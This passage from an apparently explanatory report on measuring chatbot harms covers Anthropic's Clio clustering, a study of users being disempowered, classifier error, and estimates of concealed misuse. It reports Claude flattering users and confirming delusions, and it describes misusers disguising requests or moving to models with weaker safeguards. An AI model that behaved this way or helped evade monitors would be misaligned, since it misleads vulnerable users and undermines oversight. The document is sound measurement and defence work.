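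5. *Building a hierarchy.* The model sorts the clusters, often thousands of them, into broader categories that analysts can browse.

A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Anthropic keeps k secret because it could reveal how much coordinated misuse would go unnoticed.

Clio has four privacy protections. It prompts its models to omit private information, first from the summaries and then from the cluster descriptions. It also discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Finally, a model removes any cluster descriptions that still contain private information.

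Tamkin and colleagues tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained information that could identify a person or a small group. The share fell to about 1.5% for the summaries and to zero for the cluster descriptions. A language model audited the text to produce these figures, and it was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

### What the synthetic test measured

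To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad subjects in 15 languages. Clio grouped them into small clusters without being given the subjects, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, covering 18 harmful subjects such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues say accuracy was lower partly because Claude was evasive when writing the harmful conversations and some of the subjects overlapped.

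These results show that Clio can divide traffic among common subjects, but they don't establish its recall on rare cases. The average subject made up 5% of the first set. If a harm occurred in 100 of a million conversations, missing all 100 would hardly lower overall accuracy.

False assignments could also outnumber the correct ones in such a small group. At 94% accuracy, 60,000 of a million conversations would end up under the wrong subject. If those errors were spread evenly over 20 subjects, each would gain 3,000 misplaced conversations. That makes little difference to a subject with 50,000 conversations, but it is 30 times the size of one with 100. Real errors would mostly fall on neighbouring subjects, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

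The synthetic conversations were also easier than many real ones, because Claude wrote each one about a chosen subject. A real user might mention suicide once in a long conversation about coursework. When staff compared 200 real conversations with their summaries, they judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most often, the inaccurate summaries left out some of the user's requests from a long conversation on several subjects, though the model usually kept the more harmful ones.

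But Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged half of the 200, so those 100 can't show how Clio summarises harms that the systems miss. The other 100 were chosen at random. For a harm with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, there was a 99% chance that they contained no cases.

### How rare cases disappear

Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a shorter account of the method, explains that the minimum cluster size prevents the system from exposing low-frequency topics, which might be specific to individuals. This minimum can also hide rare harms.

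Suppose Clio discards clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. In a sample of 100,000, a harm with a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 would appear about ten times, so Clio would discard it even if k-means put all ten cases in a single cluster. A sample of a million would contain about 100 cases, enough for a visible cluster. But if k-means split them into three equal groups, such as crises over debt, exams and break-ups, Clio would discard all three. The minimum number of accounts has a similar effect. If 200 harmful conversations came from only three accounts, Clio would probably discard that cluster too.

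Rare cases may not form their own cluster. K-means assigns every summary to a cluster, so ten conversations with suicidal users might be placed in a cluster of 500 with a title like "Give advice on coping with stress". An analyst who saw only the title and description would have no reason to suspect they were there.

The absence of a cluster is therefore very different from finding no cases in a random sample. If labellers had checked a million randomly sampled conversations for a harm and found none, the rule of three would put its prevalence below 3 in a million. Nobody has checked each conversation in Clio's clusters for that harm, so a missing cluster gives no such bound. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent and isn't useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. When Anthropic investigates misuse, it drops the minimum cluster sizes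 and lets a few authorised staff trace clusters back to accounts.

### Why a cluster's share is not a prevalence

Even when a harm has a visible cluster, the cluster's share of the sample can be far from the harm's prevalence, because k-means groups summaries by similarity and doesn't apply a definition of a case. For example, when Clio sorted the synthetic conversations without being given their subjects, it put many geopolitics questions into a category for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

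Several clusters can also describe the same behaviour, and then the share of any one of them underestimates how often that behaviour occurs. The share also depends on k, the number of clusters. If analysts doubled k, the average cluster would contain half as many conversations, even though the traffic hadn't changed.

For some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues drew random replies by Claude and kept one per conversation, which overrepresents long conversations. If conversations with a user in crisis averaged 20 replies and others averaged five, crises could appear up to four times as common as they were. For their figures on general use, they sampled conversations directly.

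To estimate prevalence, analysts must apply one definition to every sampled conversation. They can do this within Clio by using a yes-or-no question or a severity scale as a facet. The model that applies this facet is then an LLM judge like those in earlier sections, and the minimum cluster size doesn't affect the count. Clusters still help describe what the counted conversations have in common.

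### Measuring disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues used Clio in this way on Claude traffic from December 2025. An earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, looked at how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship, focusing mainly on their emotional well-being. Sharma and colleagues instead examined whether conversations could leave people less able to understand the world or live by their own values.

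They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't match their values. Transcripts rarely show a person's true values, so they mostly measure three kinds of *disempowerment potential*. Reality distortion potential is the risk that a conversation leaves the user with false beliefs. Value judgment distortion potential arises when users hand moral judgments over to Claude, and action distortion potential arises when they let Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages for them.

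The labeller rates each kind on four levels. For reality distortion potential, the instructions to the labeller include examples like these:

| Level | What Claude does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and admits uncertainty | Tells a user with headaches that a brain tumour is one of the less common causes and recommends a doctor |
| Mild | Flatters the user or lets questionable claims pass | Says there has been "a lot of debate" about whether phone masts caused COVID |
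| Moderate | Supports questionable beliefs without adequate caveats | Tells a user whose television clicks and flickers that a neighbour could well be spying through it |
| Severe | Confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information | Confirms over 40 messages that a user's dead mother is giving them instructions |

*Actualized* disempowerment means the transcript contains signs that the user adopted a false belief or acted against their own values. For example, a user might send a message Claude wrote, then return to say "it wasn't me".

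The sample was 1,499,397 random interactions from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened them first, with instructions to exclude purely technical work and factual questions and to keep uncertain cases. It also excluded users with malicious intent, so the published rates leave out any distortion in those conversations. It kept 110,233 interactions, or 7.35%.

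Claude Opus 4.5 then rated these for the three kinds of potential and for four "amplifying factors", including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to Claude. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also checked for signs of actualized disempowerment. The main results were as follows, with approximate counts calculated from the rates:

| Event | Share of all interactions | Number in the sample |
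|---|---|---|
| Severe reality distortion potential | 0.076% | 1,140 |
| Severe vulnerability | about 1 in 300 | 5,000 |
| Actualized reality distortion | 0.048% (95% interval 0.045% to 0.052%) | 720 |
| Actualized action distortion | 0.018% (0.016% to 0.021%) | 270 |
| Actualized value judgment distortion | none detected | 0 |

Severe potential for value judgment distortion and for action distortion each occurred in between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 interactions.

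Severe vulnerability is a much broader category than suicidal intent. It covers people in acute crisis for many reasons, including abuse, bereavement and the loss of a home. Most conversations in which users showed moderate or severe vulnerability contained no explicit sign of self-harm.

The overall rates also depend heavily on what people use Claude for. Software development made up about 40% of interactions, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle. If software fell to 10% of the traffic and the other subjects kept their relative proportions, the overall rate could rise by as much as half without any change in how Claude behaved.

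This limits what the rates can show about other chatbots. To illustrate the scale, Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. That figure assumes the same mix of uses and the same model behaviour, but they expect rates to vary substantially between companies.

### Fifty conversations and one human labeller

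To check Opus's ratings, a person rated 50 English conversations for the three kinds of potential and the four amplifying factors, giving 350 ratings. Opus's rating matched the person's exactly in 260 cases (74.29%) and was within one level in 337 (96.29%). The second measure is lenient, because on a four-level scale it counts a rating of "severe" for a moderate case as agreement.

That kind of error matters most for the published rates of severe cases. The study's clusters of reality distortion potential cover 7,200 moderate or severe conversations. About 1,140 interactions were severe, so roughly 6,000 were moderate. Suppose the true numbers were 6,000 moderate and 1,000 severe, and Opus confused the two levels one time in ten in each direction. It would correctly label 900 cases as severe and mislabel 600 moderate ones as severe. The published rate would be 50% too high, even though every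 rating was within one level of the truth.

Larger rating errors would distort the estimate even more. About 103,000 of the interactions that passed the screener had no reality distortion potential or only a mild level. If Opus rated just 1% of those as severe, it would produce about 1,030 false cases, nearly as many as the 1,140 it reported. Fifty conversations are far too few to detect an error rate of 1%. Even if none of the fifty contained such an error, the rule of three would only put the rate below about 6%.

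The agreement rate may not apply to ordinary traffic or to other languages. The conversations came from users who had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and Sharma and colleagues included extra conversations that an initial classifier had rated severe, which helps test the higher levels. Only one person labelled the conversations, so nobody can tell how often another person would have disagreed.

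The check on actualized disempowerment was weaker. Sharma and colleagues revised the prompts until the model's answers matched their own judgments on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many spurious detections across the larger dataset. The low detection rate does limit the false-positive rate, since even if every detection of actualized reality distortion were wrong, false positives would make up only about 0.048% of all interactions. But 0.048% is also the published estimate, so this limit doesn't establish what share of the detections were real. If Opus checked about 7,200 conversations for signs that users had adopted false beliefs and wrongly flagged 5% of them, half of the 720 reported cases would be false.

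Visible harm is probably a lower bound on actual harm, as Sharma and colleagues argue, but false positives could make the estimated rate of visible harm too high.

For value judgments, they found no positive example to test the classifier on, so detecting no cases in 1.5 million interactions doesn't put an upper bound on the prevalence.

Clio's clusters revealed one systematic mistake without anyone reading the transcripts. The scale for "authority projection" should capture users who treat Claude as their superior, but the second most common pattern among 539 flagged conversations was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's limitations. Cluster descriptions can expose errors that follow a pattern but are unlikely to reveal scattered ones.

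The study's privacy rules help explain why the validation is so limited. Nobody viewed user data without permission, and researchers can read few conversations other than those submitted as feedback. However, Tamkin and colleagues had staff review 100 random Claude conversations under strict access controls. A similar review of a few hundred of the 1,140 interactions labelled severe would show roughly what share were real cases.

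### What dividing by 0.9 corrects

Sharma and colleagues tested the screener separately by running both Haiku and Opus on 5,000 feedback conversations. Haiku excluded 12.07% of the conversations that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so it kept almost 90%. An obvious correction is to divide the published rates by 0.9, which raises severe reality distortion potential from 0.076% to 0.084% and actualized reality distortion from 0.048% to 0.053%.

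The second result is already above the upper bound of its published interval, 0.052%. The study's Wilson intervals account only for sampling error, which is small with 1.5 million interactions. They don't account for errors by the screener or Opus, and they treat interactions as independent, although some may come from the same user.

Dividing by 0.9 assumes that the screener misses the same share of severe cases in live traffic as it missed of moderate and severe cases in the feedback data. If severe cases are easier to recognise than moderate ones, the correction is too large. Live traffic is also quite different from the feedback data (Haiku kept 7.35% of live conversations and 21.6% of feedback ones), so its cases may be harder or easier for Haiku to spot.

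The test also treats Opus's ratings as the truth. Some of the "missed" conversations may have been false positives by Opus that the screener was right to exclude. Sharma and colleagues mention that screening might reduce false positives but did not evaluate this. The opposite error is also possible, because the 12% excludes cases that both models missed.

A full correction also needs Opus's precision and its recall on the cases that reach it. Neither is known for live traffic, but these combinations show how much they could matter for severe reality distortion potential:

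| Opus's precision | Opus's recall after screening | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.084% |
| 100% | 75% | 0.113% |
| 75% | 75% | 0.084% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.056% |
| 50% | 100% | 0.042% |

Dividing by 0.9 alone is equivalent to the first row. The third row gives the same answer because the two errors cancel. Sampling error would give an interval of only about 0.072% to 0.080% around the published 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues say the results shouldn't be read as high-precision estimates.

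### The rise in user feedback

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend over time. They used feedback data because Anthropic keeps it longer than ordinary conversations. They classified 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, with about 43,000 in every month except the last. All three kinds of disempowerment potential became more common, especially after May 2025. Among the amplifying factors, vulnerability increased the most, reaching the moderate level in about 4% of interactions by November.

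Sharma and colleagues used the same classifiers and prompts for every month, so changes in those can't explain the rise. They consider several explanations for it. These rates describe only the interactions that people chose to rate. The share with signs of actualized reality distortion reached about 1% in August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in live traffic that December, but Sharma and colleagues warn against comparing the levels in the two datasets directly.

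One possible explanation for the rise in the overall rate is that the mix of subjects changed. Software development's share of the feedback fell, while the share from high-risk subjects such as relationships and mental health grew. This can't be the whole explanation, because the rates also rose within the high-risk subjects.

Another possible explanation is that people's reasons for giving feedback changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in a month, including 20 with disempowerment potential and 400 in which Claude got something wrong. If a better model halves the number of ordinary failures, and users don't rate the conversations that no longer go wrong, 800 ratings remain. The 20 cases then make up 2.5% of ratings instead of 2%, even though their number hasn't changed. This could happen within a single subject as well as across all subjects.

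The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential get a thumbs-up more often than average. But even if every such conversation got a thumbs-up, and they stayed a constant share of thumbs-up conversations, this shift would raise their share of all rated conversations by only about 15%. The shift is evidence that the feedback changed, but it does little to explain a sharp rise.

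Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems. Sharma and colleagues think this is more plausible than a steady increase in vulnerability across the population. More disclosure would raise the measured rate of vulnerability even if the same people had been just as vulnerable a year earlier.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. But the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping at the release, so Sharma and colleagues doubt that the new models fully explain it. The models might have contributed indirectly, by attracting different users or changing how people used Claude. The feedback data can't be used to separate these effects, and the researchers don't attribute the increase to any particular model.

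## Estimating misuse by people who hide it

People who misuse a chatbot can lose their accounts if the company notices, so many try to look like ordinary users. Some users in distress also hide it, but they rarely change their behaviour to get past a classifier. Anyone counting misuse has to allow for cases that careful readers can't recognise and for users who change their behaviour once the company starts catching them.

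### Harmful work made of ordinary requests

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, contains several examples. One user in Russia asked for supplier searches, price enquiries and tender documents. Each request looked mundane, but together they formed a scheme to get around European trade controls. A Chinese app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that the studio advertised as fully human. Its instructions read like those of a normal role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

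A classifier that sees only the text cannot separate a harmful request from a harmless one with the same wording. Suppose 100 criminals and 9,900 legitimate programmers send the same request in a month. A classifier that flags it has a precision of 1%, and one that ignores it has a recall of zero. Human labellers with the same transcripts would do no better, and they might all agree that every request was harmless. If estimators measure a judge's sensitivity against such labels, the result applies only to misuse that a reader can recognise.

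The people whose misuse goes unrecognised may include the most capable ones, since Anthropic argues that openly stated malicious intent often suggests a user isn't very sophisticated. Even a full investigation may not establish what someone intended. In five biology cases, Anthropic's investigators had evidence about the users' research programmes or institutions, but the company does not assert that the scientists meant harm.

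Researchers can avoid judging intent by counting a kind of request, such as asking for help making a virus more transmissible. Labellers can identify these requests from a transcript, but the count will include those from people working on vaccines.

### Clio against the safety classifiers

When Anthropic built Clio, its tool for sorting summaries of conversations into clusters, it already had classifiers that looked for violations of its rules. Tamkin and colleagues compared the two on 500,000 random Claude conversations from 31 October to 13 November 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5. Across clusters, the average score had a correlation of 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

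This means the classifiers generally flagged more conversations in the clusters that the model rated more concerning. It doesn't show that they flagged the right number. If they had caught exactly a tenth of the misuse in every cluster, the correlation could still have been perfect.

The clusters where the two measures disagreed were more informative. The classifiers wrongly flagged job seekers' requests for résumé help, probably because attempts to track someone also contain personal details. They also flagged harmless programming questions about security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60% of conversations in a cluster about writing an "uncensored novel" with extreme content, and 31% in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

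If every conversation in the role-play cluster broke the rules, the classifiers flagged 31% of the violations there. But some of those conversations may have been within the rules, so 31% is only a rough indication of recall. Claude may also have refused some of the harmful requests that the classifiers missed.

Tamkin and colleagues treated the concern score as correct for this comparison. To check it, people scored the same 200 conversations used to check Clio's summaries, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.84 with the model's. Half of those conversations had been flagged and half were random, a mix that tends to produce a higher correlation than ordinary traffic would. The score also covers more than misuse. Its instructions give potential self-harm as an example of a "very concerning" conversation, so a cluster of users in crisis could look like misuse that the classifiers had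 missed. And if the model and the classifiers both rated a disguised request as harmless, the comparison would show no disagreement.

Clio also found abuse that could not be detected from single conversations. In one network, many automated accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. According to Tamkin and colleagues, none of these conversations broke the rules by itself, so a perfect labeller reading them one at a time would have counted no misuse. The violation was the coordination, which staff confirmed by investigating the accounts. Clio also exposed a network that used one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. All three produced a lot of similar traffic. A single user with a few varied requests would be much less likely to stand out.

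### Conversations, accounts and operations

The keyword network could count as thousands of conversations, many accounts or one operation. The choice of unit matters even more for misuse than for distress, because a group can control thousands of accounts, and many people can share an account.

The largest operation in Anthropic's 2026 report was a campaign that the company attributes to Alibaba, which used Claude's answers to train its own models. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. One of the campaign's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts, and some of the campaign's accounts also carried requests from other companies. In a biology case, a single account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to write a grant application on poxviruses. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group building software for attack drones,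 but the group used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

Suppose ten operations are active. Nine send 1,000 messages each, and the tenth sends ten million. If the company stops the tenth, misuse messages fall by 99.9%, but the number of operations falls by only 10%. To know how many groups are still at work, the company has to count operations, because the number of messages measures only the load on its systems.

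Estimators can't find the number of operations by counting them in a random sample of accounts, because an operation with 5,000 accounts is far more likely to appear than one with a single account. Each sampled account needs an extra weight of one divided by the number of accounts in its operation. If a sample of one account in 1,000 contains five from the large operation and one from a single-account operation, the estimates are:

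misusing accounts = 6 × 1,000 = 6,000

operations = 5 × 1,000/5,000 + 1 × 1,000/1 = 1,001

Nearly all of the second estimate comes from one account, so it is very imprecise. It also requires investigators to know where one operation ends and another begins. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a social media account linked to one Chinese campaign that had posted images previously shared by accounts from another. OpenAI considered this too little evidence to establish that the two campaigns were connected.

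### How enforcement changes the traffic

When a company blocks requests and bans accounts, it changes the traffic that it is measuring. A fall in the flag rate can then have several causes. In this example, the classifier raises no false flags, and its flags halve after a round of bans:

| | Misuse conversations per million | Share the classifier catches | Flags per million | Misuse on other companies' models |
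|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bans | 100 | 80% | 80 | – |
| Deterrence: half of the misuse stops | 50 | 80% | 40 | No change |
| Displacement: half moves to another company | 50 | 80% | 40 | Rises |
| Missed cases: all of it continues, better hidden | 100 | 40% | 40 | No change |

If analysts corrected the flag rate with the old sensitivity of 80%, they would get 50 per million in all three situations. A new audit of unflagged conversations could reveal the missed cases if readers can recognise them. The company would need information from other companies to tell deterrence from displacement.

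Anthropic's cases include both displacement and adaptation. In May 2026, it banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and later changed the platform to send biology prompts to more permissive models. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts in the Alibaba campaign, the traffic moved to the other pool. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on extracting cyber capabilities from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

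Misuse can also move between one company's models. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weaker models, because the classifiers on the stronger ones blocked that kind of work. An estimate for the newest model alone would have missed this user.

These cases show that displacement happens, but not how often. Investigators have nothing to write about when someone gives up after a ban, so published cases will overrepresent people who came back.

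Enforcement also affects the number of attempts per person. If users reword a blocked request five times before giving up, the number of harmful requests rises even though no more people are making them. A company that bans accounts at the first violation will record fewer violations per user than one that waits for repeated violations. Publishing separate counts of attempts, successful attempts and users would make these effects easier to see.

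### Why case counts are not rates

Companies publish far more about individual cases of misuse than about its prevalence. Their reports contain large numbers, but none of these is the share of traffic or users involved in misuse:

| Published figure | What it counts | What a rate would need |
|---|---|---|
| Over 40 networks (OpenAI, February 2024 to October 2025) | Networks that OpenAI disrupted and reported | All networks using ChatGPT, including those it didn't find or report |
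| 832 accounts (Anthropic, March 2025 to March 2026) | Accounts banned for cyber misuse that had enough detail to analyse | All accounts active in that year, and the number of misusing accounts that were missed or left out |
| About 35 research efforts (Anthropic, 30 days in 2026) | Biology work linked to adversarial states' institutions, most of it ordinary science | All biology research on the platform, and how many of the 35 were misuse |
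| Over 151 million exchanges (Anthropic, May to July 2026) | Exchanges attributed to Alibaba's campaign | All exchanges in those months, and those in other operations |

The number of cases a company reports depends partly on how many investigators it has. A team that can finish ten investigations a month will report about 120 a year, whether the platform contains 200 operations or 2,000. The number also depends on outside help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp.

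Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. Readers therefore can't tell from published cases which kinds of misuse are most common.

Adding up several companies' cases can count the same people twice. OpenAI linked an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

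The 832 accounts come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, in which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) scored each account's risk. The share with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They conclude that more people are using AI for cyber operations, and in riskier ways, but a share of selected accounts can't show that the total number is growing. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Selection alone would explain the whole rise only if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times as likely to catch and include riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is a large change, though improvements aimed at the most dangerous users would contribute to it.

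Concealment also affects comparisons between two kinds of use. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it for scams. People who ask whether a message is a scam have no reason to hide their purpose, while scammers do. If a classifier caught 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, a measured ratio of three to one would mean the two uses were equally common.

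### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method, *capture–recapture*, can also estimate how many cases of misuse two detectors both missed. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page names four sources of leads that could serve as detectors: detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information.

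Suppose detector A finds 300 cases, detector B finds 200, and 120 of these are the same. A found 120 of B's 200 cases, or 60%. If A also finds 60% of all cases, its 300 cases imply a total of 500:

total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (300 × 200) / 120 = 500

Together, the detectors found 380 different cases (300 + 200 − 120), so the estimate implies that both missed another 120. The usual 95% interval for the total number of cases is about 456 to 544.

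The calculation assumes that A's chance of finding a case doesn't depend on whether B found it. This is unlikely for misuse, because careless users are easy for every detector to catch and careful ones are hard. The same three counts could come from a population twice as large:

| | True cases | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless users | 250 | 200 | 140 | 112 |
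| Careful users | 750 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

Within each group, the detectors work independently, and the formula gives the right total. For all cases together, it gives 500 instead of the true 1,000, because A finds 60% of B's cases but only 30% of all cases. The interval doesn't reflect this error because it accounts only for chance. Separate estimates for each group would solve the problem, but investigators don't know which of the missing users are careful.

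Cases that neither detector can ever find are a worse problem, because another 5,000 of them would not change the three counts. Two classifiers that read only single conversations would both miss something like the keyword network, however many other cases they found.

Shared leads also make the estimate too low. If the enforcement team passes its cases to the people who run the detection tools, the overlap grows even though neither detector has become better at finding new cases.

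Other errors make the estimate too high. If 60 of A's cases are false alarms that B didn't raise, the correct calculation is 240 × 200 / 120, or 400. If investigators fail to recognise 30 of the 120 matches because the same group appears under different accounts, the estimate rises to 667. If A's bans remove 60 of the shared cases before B can see them, B finds only 140 cases, shares 60 of them with A, and the estimate becomes 700.

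Analysts can avoid some of these errors by running both detectors separately on the same stored traffic, confirming every case and matching cases by operation. Using detectors that rely on different kinds of evidence, such as the text of conversations and tips from other companies, also helps. Carefully reading a random sample would be a better second detector, because its cases wouldn't be concentrated among those that A finds easily, but the sample would have to be very large to contain enough cases.

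Even then, the method estimates only misuse that at least one detector could find. A company with these results could report an estimate of about 500 cases and explain that shared blind spots probably make it too low. If investigators have confirmed all 380 cases the company found, 380 is a firm minimum.

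## Comparing rates over time and between models

When a company publishes a second estimate to show whether things have improved, the rate may differ from the first even if the underlying behaviour is the same. The company may have changed its definition. McBain and colleagues applied two definitions of a mental-health conversation to the same traffic and got rates that differed by a factor of 23. The company may also have replaced its classifier, or people may have started using the chatbot for other things, which changes the messages in the denominator. Or the old classifier may mislabel a new model's answers because they are worded differently.

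### A changing mix of requests

OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows how much the use of ChatGPT's consumer plans has changed since July 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the files behind it, which classify a million messages a month. Some of the largest changes are:

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
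|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Anything related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Sent by users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |

Suppose 0.01% of work messages and 0.06% of other messages show signs of a crisis, and neither rate changes. With the work shares in the table, the overall rate would still rise from 0.034% to 0.044%, an increase of 28%, only because a smaller share of messages is now about work.

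The mix can even hide an improvement. Suppose the rate among non-work messages falls from 0.06% to 0.05% over the same period. The overall rate still rises, from 0.034% to 0.037%. *Standardisation* removes this effect by applying each period's rates to one fixed mix:

standardised rate = sum over kinds of message of (share in the reference month × current rate for that kind)

With July 2024 as the reference month, the standardised rate falls from 0.034% to 0.029%. Analysts should publish both the unstandardised rate, which shows how common these messages are now, and the standardised rate, which shows how much of the change is not due to shifts in the traffic mix.

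Standardisation only works if analysts choose the right categories. Chatterji and colleagues found that the fall in ChatGPT's work share came mainly from existing users changing their habits, rather than from new users with different habits. Standardising by sign-up date would therefore leave most of the shift in place. Broad topics can also hide important changes. Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in their data. If all cases of some harm came from that category and its share grew to 2.9%, the overall rate would rise by about half, while the shares of the main topics would hardly change.

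A category's share of messages can fall while its number of messages rises. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages fell from 47% to 27% of the total, but their daily number rose from 213 million to 716 million.

Rates per user can rise simply because people send more messages, since each extra message is another chance for a harmful interaction or a false flag. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages per active user grew in every sign-up cohort.

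Sampling can alter a trend too. Signals and the paper by Chatterji and colleagues used the same classifier prompts and covered many of the same months. In the paper, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% in the year after July 2024. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), Signals shows a smaller rise, from 16.7% to 18.3%, by June 2025. The paper sampled one message per conversation, while Signals samples messages directly, which may explain part of the gap. Search Engine Journal found no explanation in the release. Each new version of Signals also revises earlier months, so comparisons between months should use figures from the same version.

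### When the classifier misreads a new model

Now suppose the mix stays fixed and a company replaces its model. Under both models, 20% of responses in some difficult situation are bad. The classifier's specificity is 95% for both, but it catches 90% of the old model's bad responses and only 60% of the new model's. The new model might give the same dangerous advice in a warmer tone, for example, with a disclaimer at the end. The measured rates are:

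old model: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%

new model: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 16%

The company could announce a 27% improvement when the true rate had not changed. Correcting both figures with the old model's error rates increases the apparent improvement to 35%, because the Rogan–Gladen formula then gives 20% for the old model and (0.16 − 0.05)/0.85, or 12.9%, for the new one. With a sensitivity of 60% for the new model, the formula gives 20% for both.

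The 30-point drop is hypothetical, but style does affect judges. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) measured how safety judges' miss and false-alarm rates changed when the same material was presented in different styles. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes judges that favour longer answers or answers from related models, and notes that developers have corrected the length preference unevenly. Bentley and colleagues' judge also agreed much more closely with clinicians on one chatbot's conversations than on another's.

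A large enough improvement is hard to explain by a drop in the classifier's sensitivity alone. To produce OpenAI's reported 65% fall in non-compliant responses, sensitivity would have to drop from 90% to about 32%, even if the classifier raised no false flags. Smaller improvements need a separate check of the classifier on each model.

### Fiedler's tests of shared calibration

Human labels are expensive, so a company that has measured its judge's error rates on one model will want to reuse them for the next. Lee and colleagues showed that reusing them is valid if the judge's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Fiedler studied what happens when the verdicts also depend on which model wrote the answer.

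In his simulations, two models differed in accuracy by five percentage points. He varied Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) and the difference in J between the models. When J was 0.3 for both, the difference in the raw verdicts was only 1.5 points, or 30% of the true difference. As the gap in J widened, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with one shared calibration became steadily more biased. Once the gap reached 0.3, this estimate was further from the truth than the raw comparison, and its intervals contained the truth less often. The intervals from PPI++, with labels from each model, stayed close to their stated 95% coverage.

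Fiedler then used MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. A judge read their reasoning, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. For the shared calibration, Fiedler used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the current model and Gemma its replacement. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the estimated differences (Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals) were:

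| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The wrong model already scored higher on the raw verdicts. The shared correction more than doubled the error with Mistral Large as judge and increased it by about 60% with Gemma 4. The main cause was that judge sensitivity differed between the models. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. When Fiedler applied the error rates measured on Qwen to Gemma 3, its estimated accuracy was 24%, although its true accuracy was 77%. Gemma 4 underrated Gemma 3 even though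 they are from the same family, so judges don't always favour models from their own family.

Separate calibration helped, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate of the difference had the right direction but was too large.

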